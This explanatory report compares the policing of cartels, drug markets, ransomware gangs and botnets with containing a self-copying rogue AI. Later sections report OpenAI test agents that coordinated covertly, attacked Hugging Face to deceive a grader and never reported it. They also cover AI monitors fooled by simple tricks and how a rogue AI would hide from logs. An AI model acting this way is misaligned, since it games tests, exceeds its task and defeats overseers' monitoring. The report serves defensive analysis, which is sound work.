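Recent cases partly fit this pattern. In July 2024 American agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, after a son of his former partner Joaquín Guzmán brought him to the United States by plane. Zambada said the son had kidnapped him. By September the two men's followers were at war in the state of Sinaloa, where more than 1,000 people died within a year. The betrayal gave them a reason to fight that an ordinary arrest would not have. Over the same period, murders nationwide fell by about a third, by the government's count. In February 2026 Mexican soldiers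 killed Nemesio Oseguera, the head of the Jalisco cartel, and his followers burned vehicles and blocked roads across much of the country.

### Extra police on a few streets

Street crime moves much less than the drug trade. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) measured displacement around two small areas of Jersey City, one known for drugs and violence and the other for prostitution. Police sharply increased policing in both areas, for example assigning nine officers to the drug area instead of two, but gave the surrounding blocks no extra attention. Observers watched the streets for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times in all.

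Visible prostitution fell by almost 70 per cent in the target area in the first month. After adjustment for citywide trends, it fell by 38 to 64 per cent in the surrounding blocks. Drug activity also fell around the drug area, though those declines could have been due to chance.

Interviews with people the police had arrested suggested why so few had moved. They lived nearby, knew whom they could ask for help, and expected violence if they sold drugs on somebody else's territory. One said that elsewhere "it ain't your turf". Some did change their methods. For example, prostitutes arranged to meet clients instead of waiting on the street. The study covered only two places and didn't compare them with similar places that had no extra police, but other research has found similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed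 78 tests of policing focused on small high-crime areas. Crime fell noticeably in 62 of them, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

A wider review by Guerette and Bowers covered 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the review found displacement in 26 per cent of 572 tests and a diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. However, almost half the tests were for movement to another place, and only 9 per cent were for a change of method. Researchers can also miss offenders who move to another city or take up internet fraud.

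The strongest contrary evidence comes from Bogotá, where the city randomly assigned extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither to 1,919 streets. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that 756 of the streets got about 169 minutes of patrols a day instead of 92, for eight months. The two measures together prevented an estimated 100 crimes on the streets that received them. But crime rose nearby, and the best estimate for the whole city was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2 per cent. That increase could be due to chance, but the results appear to rule out a fall of more than 2 or 3 per cent.

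The extra crimes amounted to roughly one for every 90 nearby streets. A small study could easily miss a change of that size, and the median study of this kind had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each group. Property crime accounted for the estimated increase, while violent crime fell by 177. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief deterred by a patrol still wants money, but the urge to fight may pass within an hour.

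### Online drug markets

Street dealers are hard to follow when they move, but online sellers are easier to follow because they often keep the same user name and encryption key when they change sites, so that customers will recognise them. Customers' reviews also give a rough record of sales.

In November 2014, American and European police seized Silk Road 2.0 and several other online drug markets in Operation Onymous, but two of the largest, Agora and Evolution, stayed open. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), found that trade recovered within a couple of months. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise, which suggests the remaining dealers and newcomers could easily meet the demand.

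Police made use of displacement in Operation Bayonet in 2017. Dutch police secretly took over the market Hansa in June and kept it running. In early July, American authorities and their partners shut down AlphaBay, the largest market, and thousands of its users moved to Hansa. The Dutch police recorded passwords, read messages and collected buyers' addresses until they closed the site on 20 July. Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh later found that sellers who moved from Hansa to another market, Dream Market, were more likely than those from AlphaBay to start again under new identities. The new identities made these sellers harder to trace, but they lost the reputations they had built up.

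Online drug sales eventually recovered from Bayonet too. But unlike an ordinary takedown, in which police seize or disable a criminal group's sites, Bayonet gave sellers a reason to distrust whichever market they moved to next. Ransomware gangs that rebrand after a takedown face a similar choice between keeping a known name and escaping attention.

### Punishing violence more than trafficking

If the police cannot stop the drug trade, they may still be able to make it less violent. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing proposes conditional repression, in which the state keeps some pressure on all traffickers but cracks down much harder on those who use violence. In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), he argues that cracking down equally hard on all traffickers gives them little reason to avoid violence.

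To use invented figures, suppose a gang earns 100 from drugs and would gain another 10 by attacking the police, because frightened officers would accept smaller bribes.

| | Gang avoids violence | Gang attacks police |
|---|---|---|
| Crackdown costs 40 either way | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 + 10 − 40 = 70 |
| Crackdown costs 20, or 60 after violence | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 + 10 − 60 = 50 |

The gang does better by attacking under the first policy and by staying peaceful under the second. The second policy is meant to encourage the gang to switch from fighting to selling quietly.

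Lessing's earlier research, as summarised by Calderón and colleagues, compared Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and found that crackdowns worked better when they were conditional on traffickers' violence. From 2008, police in Rio de Janeiro occupied some of the city's favelas. They often announced operations in advance so that gangs could leave, and cared more about guns than drug sales. Shoot-outs with the police became much rarer for several years, but the programme broke down as the state ran out of money and police abuses eroded its local support.

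Conditional repression is hard to maintain because opponents can accuse the government of tolerating drug dealers. The police also have to know who committed each attack. If they often get it wrong, a gang can stage violence to direct the crackdown at a rival, and gangs gain nothing by staying peaceful.

### What makes crime move

Crime is most likely to move when the motive for it lasts. Cocaine users keep buying after an arrest, so somebody can always earn money by supplying them. By contrast, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a London crackdown on street prostitution after which many women gave up the trade because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

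How easily a network can replace someone depends on how scarce that person's skills and contacts are. Street dealers are easy to replace because they need little training, but a group that loses its only chemist may have to stop production. Whether offenders move depends on what they would have to leave behind. Jersey City's dealers would have lost their contacts and their safety by moving a few blocks, while online sellers could take their user names with them. Traffickers supplying Europe have also changed both routes and methods. UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) describes a shift away from large shipments and the big North Sea ports towards smaller ports in southern Europe.

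A rogue AI that needed computing power would have a lasting motive to seek it and no ties to a neighbourhood, so it would probably move more like an online seller than a street dealer. Shutting down one server might only send it to another. Defenders might do better to prepare the places it was likely to go next before forcing it to move, as police did with Hansa.

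## How well do the police do against ransomware gangs and botnets?

A ransomware gang can rebuild faster than a cocaine cartel, because most of what it owns is software. Its main tool is a program that scrambles the files on a victim's computers. The gang then demands payment, usually in cryptocurrency, for the key that restores them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Fortune (2021) reported that victims include local governments, hospitals and school districts.

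Most ransomware gangs divide the work between developers and affiliates. The developers write the ransomware, run a website that names the victims, and rent the service to affiliates, who break into companies and keep most of the ransom. LockBit, for several years the largest gang, worked this way, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker's Arrest in the US*. Affiliates often buy access to a company's network from other criminals, some of whom run botnets.

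A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have secretly infected and control remotely. It can contain hundreds to millions of machines, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”*. The owner of an infected laptop may notice nothing while the criminals use it to steal passwords, install ransomware or attack other computers.

Ransomware and botnet gangs are the closest human parallel to a rogue AI. They can copy their code in seconds, run it on other people's machines in dozens of countries, and restore it from a backup after police seize a server. Nobody can surround a program the way an army trapped the last Tamil Tigers on a strip of coast. But the gangs' members still want money, fear prison and have to trust one another, and several of the best police operations exploited this.

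### Foreign evidence and Russian suspects

Investigators usually start by asking for records from the company that rents the gang its server. If the company is abroad, the request traditionally goes through both countries' governments, a procedure called mutual legal assistance. This procedure takes an average of 10 months, according to the European Commission's *E-evidence*, while a gang can change servers in an afternoon.

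The European Union has shortened this delay without giving police access to anything new. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state has been able to send an order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider generally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*. These orders will not help much with a hosting company in Russia that does no business in the EU.

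Even with good evidence, police may be unable to arrest anyone. Many of the leading gangs speak Russian, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. In 2021 the US Treasury said that Russian intelligence had recruited criminal hackers and given them safe harbour, according to Fortune.

Russia protects ransomware gangs only under certain conditions. Most Russian malware is designed to avoid Russian computers, and most of the hackers Russia is publicly known to have arrested had stolen from or targeted Russians, according to DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024). Recorded Future (2025) describes a series of prominent arrests since 2024 as a break with Russia's old policy of almost complete non-interference. Lypko (2026), in *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors*, calls the impunity that remains "politically granted, conditionally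 maintained, and always revocable". Like Pakistan with the Taliban, Russia hosts these gangs by choice, not because it is too weak to stop them, so a gang's fate there depends largely on how useful or embarrassing it is to the government.

### Court orders to clean private computers

If police cannot reach the criminals, they can try to free the infected machines. But the machines belong to the victims, and American agents normally need a warrant to search someone's computer or delete anything from it. Until December 2016, a federal judge could generally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's district. To search a nationwide botnet, agents would have had to apply in all 94 districts at once, which the US Department of Justice called impractical, if not impossible.

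An amendment to the rules of criminal procedure loosened a territorial restraint on searches inside the United States but kept most of the procedural restraints. One judge can now approve a remote search of hacked computers in five or more districts. Agents must still show probable cause, which means a fair probability that they will find evidence or tools of a crime. They usually have 14 days to carry out the search and must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). A judge can let them delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days, to avoid warning the criminals.

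The FBI used this kind of authority in April 2021, after hackers had broken into thousands of email servers that ran Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small programs that let them get back in. Microsoft had published a fix on 2 March, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had web shells at the end of the month. The FBI sent each server a command, through the hackers' own web shell, to delete only that web shell. It did not fix the original flaw or look for other malware, and it emailed the owners afterwards, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. A hacker could therefore have broken into a server again if its owner had still not installed the fix.

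A larger operation, which ended in January 2025, removed PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal information. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia had paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that infected computers still contacted for instructions. It then found a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it damaged nothing else, obtained nine warrants from August 2024 onwards, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

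Outside the United States, the clean-up was much less complete. Sekoia sent the command to 5,539 internet addresses in 10 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. About 2.5 million addresses had contacted Sekoia's server over six months. That figure greatly overstates the number of infected machines, because a computer's address can change every day, but the server still received tens of thousands of contacts daily. Most countries lacked a legal basis for sending the command, or a government willing to find one, although it would have worked almost anywhere.

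The FBI entered these computers without their owners' consent or prior knowledge, so the owners had no chance to object. A badly tested command could have disabled thousands of machines. The warrants gave a judge some control over this risk and required the FBI to explain publicly what it had done. It is hard to say how many extra infections the months of legal work allowed, but PlugX had been spreading for years before anyone applied for a warrant.

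A botnet's design also determines how much police have to do on private machines. Russian military intelligence controlled the Cyclops Blink botnet through a small number of devices. The FBI disabled those without having to enter the thousands of others, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass instructions to one another, so police have no central server to seize. To stop one such botnet, Kelihos, the FBI sent the infected computers new routing information that made them connect only to a server it controlled.

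Police used a similar method on 31 August 2026 against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet from 2003 that at its peak gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Its survival for more than twenty years shows how long software with no central server can last, even when it can't plan its own escape.

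### Emotet, Hive and LockBit

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million computers and whose operators sold ransomware gangs access to them. The police gained control of several hundred servers and used them to send infected machines a file that removed Emotet in April. Emotet returned that November, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers they already controlled. Microsoft had attacked TrickBot under a court order in October 2020, but TrickBot had survived. Emotet never regained its old size and had only about 130,000 infected machines in March 2022. The police operation therefore stopped Emotet for about ten months and left it weaker afterwards.

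In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang that had attacked more than 1,500 victims and collected over $100 million. Agents stayed for seven months and copied decryption keys. They gave more than 300 keys to organisations under attack, then about 1,000 more to earlier victims. In January 2023 the FBI and its European partners seized Hive's servers and websites.

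The FBI estimated that the keys had saved victims $130 million, the total that Hive had demanded. The true saving was probably smaller, because some victims would have refused to pay or bargained the price down. Even so, the months of quiet access may have done more good than the seizure. The FBI also found that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack, so it could have helped many of the others only by reading the gang's records. Hive never returned under that name, but in October 2023 a new gang, Hunters International, appeared with much of Hive's code, which it said it had bought.

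The operation against LockBit in February 2024 also targeted its reputation. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and others seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They then used LockBit's website, keeping its layout and countdown clocks, to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a message from the police addressing them by user name. The NCA announced that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete in return for payment. In May it named the gang's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

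*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that LockBit had a new website within a week of the police operation. The operation failed to keep LockBit offline, but the gang's business shrank. The NCA reported in May that the number of affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. According to the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis, payments to the gang were about 79 per cent lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first. LockBit could replace a server in days, but affiliates who feared that the police had their real names could move to other gangs. Many did, so LockBit's business fell by more than ransomware overall. LockBit released a new version of its program in September 2025 and began to recover.

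### The rounds of Operation Endgame

TrickBot's revival of Emotet showed the danger of attacking one botnet and leaving its partners alone. Operation Endgame, which European and American police began in May 2024, therefore targets several tools at once. It concentrates on the malware that gets ransomware gangs into a victim's network, such as programs that steal passwords or install other programs. Many gangs depend on the same tools, so one operation can affect them all.

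| Round | Some of the malware targeted | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Bumblebee, Pikabot, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, Bumblebee, TrickBot | About 300 | About 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

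The June 2026 figures come from *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026), which also reports that investigators restricted the use of criminal cryptocurrency worth over €41 million. The November 2026 figures come from *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Greg Otto, 2026).

Police have targeted several malware families more than once. Bumblebee was active again within five months of the first round. Police attacked StealC in June 2026 and found another 102 servers to dismantle in November. In August 2023, the FBI obtained a warrant under the amended rule and removed Qakbot from infected computers (US Department of Justice, 2023), but it reappeared that December.

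The number of seizures measures what the police did, not how much crime they prevented. Losing a server does little harm to a gang that rents them by the month. Some of the other results are harder for criminals to reverse. In November 2026 police cleaned 681 hacked websites that had been spreading Gootloader, and began giving 6.4 million victims a way to check whether criminals had their passwords. Once a victim changes a stolen password, the thief can no longer use it, whichever country the thief lives in.

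### How soon attacks return

Ransomware gangs publish too little about their business for anyone to measure a takedown's effect precisely. Researchers know much more about booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working. A subscription can cost a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters often display running totals of their attacks, and researchers can also detect attacks independently with decoy machines.

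In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues, who had been helping the police monitor the market, found that 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already been hit once. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

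After the first round, the returning sites' new addresses received 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the seized ones had. But the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent, and recovered within about six weeks. The second round had no clear effect. Customers had apparently found other sellers, and two booters responsible for more than half of the self-reported attacks had survived both rounds.

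The six-week dip may overstate what the police achieved. Vu and colleagues found that in two of their four datasets, attacks had also fallen around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The sellers may also have been learning to avoid American companies, which had registered 88 per cent of the addresses seized in the first round but 69 per cent of the 13 seized in the second. With so few addresses, the difference could be chance.

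An earlier seizure of 15 booter addresses in December 2018 had a similar result. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that the seizure cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks, while Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks recovered after about six weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a large internet exchange and two service providers and also found only a temporary reduction.

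Some less dramatic measures had longer-lasting effects. When HackForums, a popular hackers' website, closed its section for booters in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks, according to Collier and colleagues. From December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended.

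Warnings probably work better on a 15-year-old gamer than on a professional criminal, so this result may not apply to ransomware. But ransomware developers could probably return as quickly as the booters did. The booters' speed depended on how easily they could restore a copy of their site, and ransomware developers have the same ability and far more money.

In *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Vu and colleagues conclude that the fight against booters is "not a battle with a single victory point". They would count it as a success if repeated pressure turned booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. They do not expect booters to be eliminated.

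### Are victims paying less?

Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency to accounts it links to gangs. The table combines its estimates with approximate counts of the victims gangs name on their websites.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, first estimate | $457m | $1.1bn | $813m | $820m |
| Payments, later estimate | $567m | $1.25bn | $892m | Perhaps over $900m |
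| Share of victims paying | 79% | 72% | 63% | 28% |
| Victims named by gangs | About 2,700 | About 4,000 | 5,000–6,000 | About 8,000 |

The shares and the recent totals come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Both report that payments fell by 8 per cent in 2025, based on a comparison of Chainalysis's first estimate for 2025 with its revised estimate for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost the same, so the fall will disappear if Chainalysis raises its 2025 estimate as much as it raised the one for 2024.

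Payments therefore seem to have dropped in 2024 and then levelled off, still well above their 2022 level. The total depends on three things:

total = number of victims × share who pay × average payment

In 2025 the number of victims rose by about 50 per cent, and the share who paid fell from 63 to 28 per cent. If both figures describe the same victims, the number of payments changed by a factor of:

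1.5 × (28 ÷ 63) ≈ 0.67

Gangs attacked more organisations, but about a third fewer victims paid. The total paid fell by only 8 per cent, so the average payment must have risen by nearly 40 per cent.

All these figures have weaknesses. Gangs name mostly victims who have not paid, and they sometimes invent victims or relist old ones. Chainalysis cannot count payments to accounts it has not identified. The share who pay depends heavily on whom researchers ask. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, reports that 48 per cent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the four-year average. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs for victims, reported that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15 per cent paid when the gang had stolen data without encrypting it, according to Coveware's *Adverse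 cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

### Policing, backups and refusal

Takedowns cannot be the main reason victims refuse to pay, because payment rates had already fallen before police acted against LockBit and the targets of Operation Endgame. Among Coveware's clients, the share who paid fell from about 85 per cent in early 2019 to 29 per cent in late 2023. Over those years, insurers began to demand better security, and more companies prepared for an attack.

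Better backups probably explain only part of why victims refuse to pay. A company that can restore its files does not need the key, but Sophos found in 2025 that only 54 per cent of victims with encrypted data had restored it from backups, the lowest share in six years. Backups also cannot make a thief delete stolen files, so victims who refuse to pay for deletion probably do so more out of distrust. Coveware says victims have become more aware that the outcome of paying can be unpredictable.

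The police added to that distrust by revealing that LockBit had kept data after victims paid, so their effect is hard to separate from victims' own decisions. The best evidence that policing directly reduced payments is the drop in 2024, most of which came in the second half of the year, after the LockBit operation. But ALPHV, another leading gang, had shut down in March after keeping a $22 million ransom that it owed to an affiliate. The FBI had seized ALPHV's website three months earlier, which may have encouraged its leaders to take the money and leave. Nobody can say how much of the decline the police caused.

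### AI on both sides in 2026

AI can do some of the work that gangs have needed skilled affiliates to do. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its model Claude to break into and extort at least 17 organisations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did much of what an affiliate does by hand, although ransom was not the goal.

Investigators also use AI, which helped police and Microsoft disable more than 200 malware servers in the June 2026 round of Endgame, according to *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten* (Schurter, 2026). The server count does not show how much time AI saved.

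The effect of police action on ransomware as a whole is not yet clear. Sophos found that 56 per cent of attacks succeeded in encrypting data, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, but attackers could have improved for reasons unrelated to policing. AI may help police most with tasks that are slow for technical reasons, such as taking apart new malware, but it cannot remove political obstacles such as Russia's refusal to extradite suspects.

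The police attack on LockBit's reputation worked because affiliates had to trust the people who ran the service. If AI agents let one criminal do the work of a developer and several affiliates, police may also lose this method, one of their better ones, because there would be no affiliates to frighten away.

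## How does a self-copying AI differ from a human insurgent?

Police weakened LockBit by showing its affiliates that they had been identified. This tactic would not have worked on the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which worked together for no pay and could not go to prison. Many findings about insurgents and gangs depend on facts about people, such as how slowly they multiply, what they fear and what they need from their neighbours. A self-copying AI would differ from people in most of these ways, though some of the differences would help its opponents.

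### The July 2026 attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records of about 1,300 agents over six days at OpenAI. On 8 July the company began tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, but this was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. An agent with one of the impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others in a system they all used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

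The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the grader. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not check the agents' methods, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers.

Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept exploring them. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. Between three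 and six agents considered reporting what was going on to a human or someone outside, but none did.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but do not identify it. Activity had already fallen considerably, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the grader, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

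The investigators had more records than they could read, so they relied on AI agents, including a model that had taken part in the attack. They do not think the model deceived them, but they cannot be sure, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word fits these agents badly if it suggests a rebellion, because they were cheating on a test. OpenAI also launched all of them, so they did not multiply on their own. The attack is therefore good evidence of how AI agents can cooperate without permission, but offers little evidence of how they would spread.

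### Ten differences

| | Human insurgents | Self-copying AI | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Must persuade and train recruits | A new copy has all the original's skills | AI |
| Fear of death or prison | Strong in most people | Losing one copy may matter little | AI |
| Civilian support | Need food, shelter and silence | Needs no goodwill, but needs other people's computers | Unclear |
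| Sanctuary | Usually one or two neighbouring countries | Suitable computers anywhere, in many countries at once | AI |
| Defectors | Common and sometimes decisive | May be rare, but defenders can study captured copies | Unclear |
| Unity | Leaders quarrel and factions split | Copies start out with the same aims | AI, at least at first |
| Aims | Often include something a government can grant | Might be trivial, or impossible to grant | Unclear |
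| Speed | Campaigns usually take years | An attack can spread in hours | AI |
| Chips and power | Can live for years without either | Cannot run without both | Defenders |
| Shared weaknesses | People differ | A flaw in one copy may exist in all of them | Defenders |

Counting the rows that favor each side would be a poor way to decide who has the advantage. If defenders controlled every suitable chip, for instance, the AI's speed would help it little.

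### Replacement, fear and unity

Japanese police stopped Aum Shinrikyo's attacks by arresting people the group could not replace, such as its chemists, but any copy of an AI can be replaced. Leadership can also pass easily from one agent to another. Mexican cartels have fought wars over succession, whereas in July the agent that had started the message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, and that second agent went on to direct much of the work.

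Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would help the others learn about the grader. One went ahead after being asked in a message to accept "permadeath". However, many volunteers had little to lose, because they had little of their budget left or had reasoned that they could no longer pass. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own because the risk to its score was too high. Threatening something an AI has been trained to pursue might therefore influence it, even though the threat of prison could not.

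Prison and fines still deter the people who build and run AI systems. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Such liability would give a company a reason to prevent an escape, but it would not deter copies that have already escaped.

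The July agents shared their discoveries freely, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. But some agents ignored requests to leave shared files alone, and one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 then adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. A defender might be able to spread distrust among such agents with forged messages, much as Dutch police made drug sellers distrust online markets, but signatures would make this harder. Copies might also become less united over time if they changed themselves or took on different tasks.

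Part of the reason for the lack of defectors may be that nobody had given the agents even an address for reporting the attack. Some agents that considered reporting it reasoned that they had no way to do so, and they did not look for one. Mafia members began to testify in large numbers only after governments offered them protection and shorter sentences.

### Computers, havens and speed

The guerrillas in Malaya depended on villagers for food, whereas an AI needs electricity and advanced chips. A fighter who runs out of supplies can go home and farm, but a copy of the AI without a suitable computer is only a file. It can wait, as Segerie pointed out, but it cannot steal or plan anything while it waits.

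Using someone else's computers also leaves traces. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an AI hiding inside a company would have to evade network monitoring and keep its activity out of billing records and cloud logs. If anyone became suspicious, all the records would have to be consistent with one another.

An AI outside its developer's systems would have many more places to hide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once copies are loose in an open environment, no party can shut them all down. A state could pressure one country that sheltered copies, as Turkey pressured Syria, while other copies kept running elsewhere. But a haven for thousands of copies would need large data centres, which are harder to hide than a guerrilla camp. Their supply of new chips would also be easier to cut off than a camp's supplies.

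The July attack also moved faster than most legal procedures. At about 4.40 in the morning on 11 July, an agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. By four in the afternoon, agents were running their own programs there. The European Union's new rules give a company up to eight hours to hand over data in an emergency, so even if an order had been issued at 4.40, the data might not have arrived until 12.40 in the afternoon.

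It is harder to say which side an AI's aims would favour. The July agents wanted a passing grade, which OpenAI could have given them without losing anything. An AI that sought control of the world's computers would be more like al-Qaida, which wanted something no single government could grant.

### One weakness in every copy

The FBI had a single command that made each copy of the PlugX malware delete itself, but no government has an order that makes every insurgent go home. If defenders captured a copy of a rogue AI, they could run it thousands of times on isolated machines to look for a similar weakness, such as a message that makes it reveal itself.

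They would need to find the weakness before the AI changed itself enough to remove it. Defenders can also share a weakness if they all rely on one model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, placed its researcher David Rein inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for ways a misbehaving AI could escape notice. He found that simple tricks reliably fooled the AI monitor that checked other agents' work, according to 80,000 Hours. But the AI models he tested were very bad at using these tricks, even with his help.

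### A simple model of growth and removal

A formula from population biology shows how growth, removal and computing power interact. All the numbers here are illustrative:

change in N per day = gN(1 − N/K) − rN

N is the number of running copies, and K is the most that the available computing power could support. The growth rate, g, is how fast copies multiply when computers are plentiful, and r is the share of copies that defenders remove each day. Growth slows as N approaches K because fewer computers are left for new copies.

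While copies are few, N/K is close to zero, and their number rises if g is greater than r. If they double every week:

g = ln 2 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.1 per day

To eliminate the AI, defenders must find and remove copies in less than about ten days on average. For a human movement that doubles every two years, the limit is about three years. Defenders who take two weeks to find the average copy will therefore fail, even though a government that takes two years to catch the average insurgent will eventually win.

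If r is below g, the number of copies settles at:

N = K(1 − r/g)

| Average survival of a copy | Copies if K is 10,000 | Copies if K is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 7,500 | 750 |
| 20 days | 5,000 | 500 |
| 12.5 days | 2,000 | 200 |
| 8 days | 0 eventually | 0 eventually |

Cutting the AI's access to computing power by 90 per cent removes 90 per cent of the copies but does not eliminate the AI, and defenders still have only ten days to find the average copy. Slowing the AI's growth gives them more time. If identity checks on people who rent computers made copies double every month instead of every week, defenders would have about 43 days.

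Eliminating every copy can take a long time even when defenders delete copies fast enough to shrink the population. If copies survive eight days on average and K is 10,000, reducing 1,000 copies to one would take nearly nine months. If they survive five days, it would take about ten weeks. The effect of a single mass deletion may not last either. If 5,000 copies were surviving for 20 days on average and defenders deleted 90 per cent of them at once, the number would be back to 2,500 in just over six weeks.

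The model's most misleading simplification is that every copy is equally easy to find. Suppose 95 per cent of copies last two days and 5 per cent are well hidden and last 60. Average survival is 4.9 days, well below the limit, but the number of hidden copies will keep growing if they can make others that are equally well hidden. Defenders need to find the best-hidden copies quickly, and they may be failing to do so even when average survival is short.

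### How long could a rogue AI last?

METR wrote in a 2024 analysis that rogue replication by future AI systems could plausibly happen on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models still could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warned that even people with few resources might soon be able to release self-copying agents on purpose. Police could arrest these people as ordinary criminals, but the arrests would not remove the copies.

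METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against countermeasures. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months and planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

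Rein estimated that if a model kept taking rogue actions, Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. In the illustrative model, defenders could still eliminate copies that doubled weekly after a delay of a few days, but not after three weeks.

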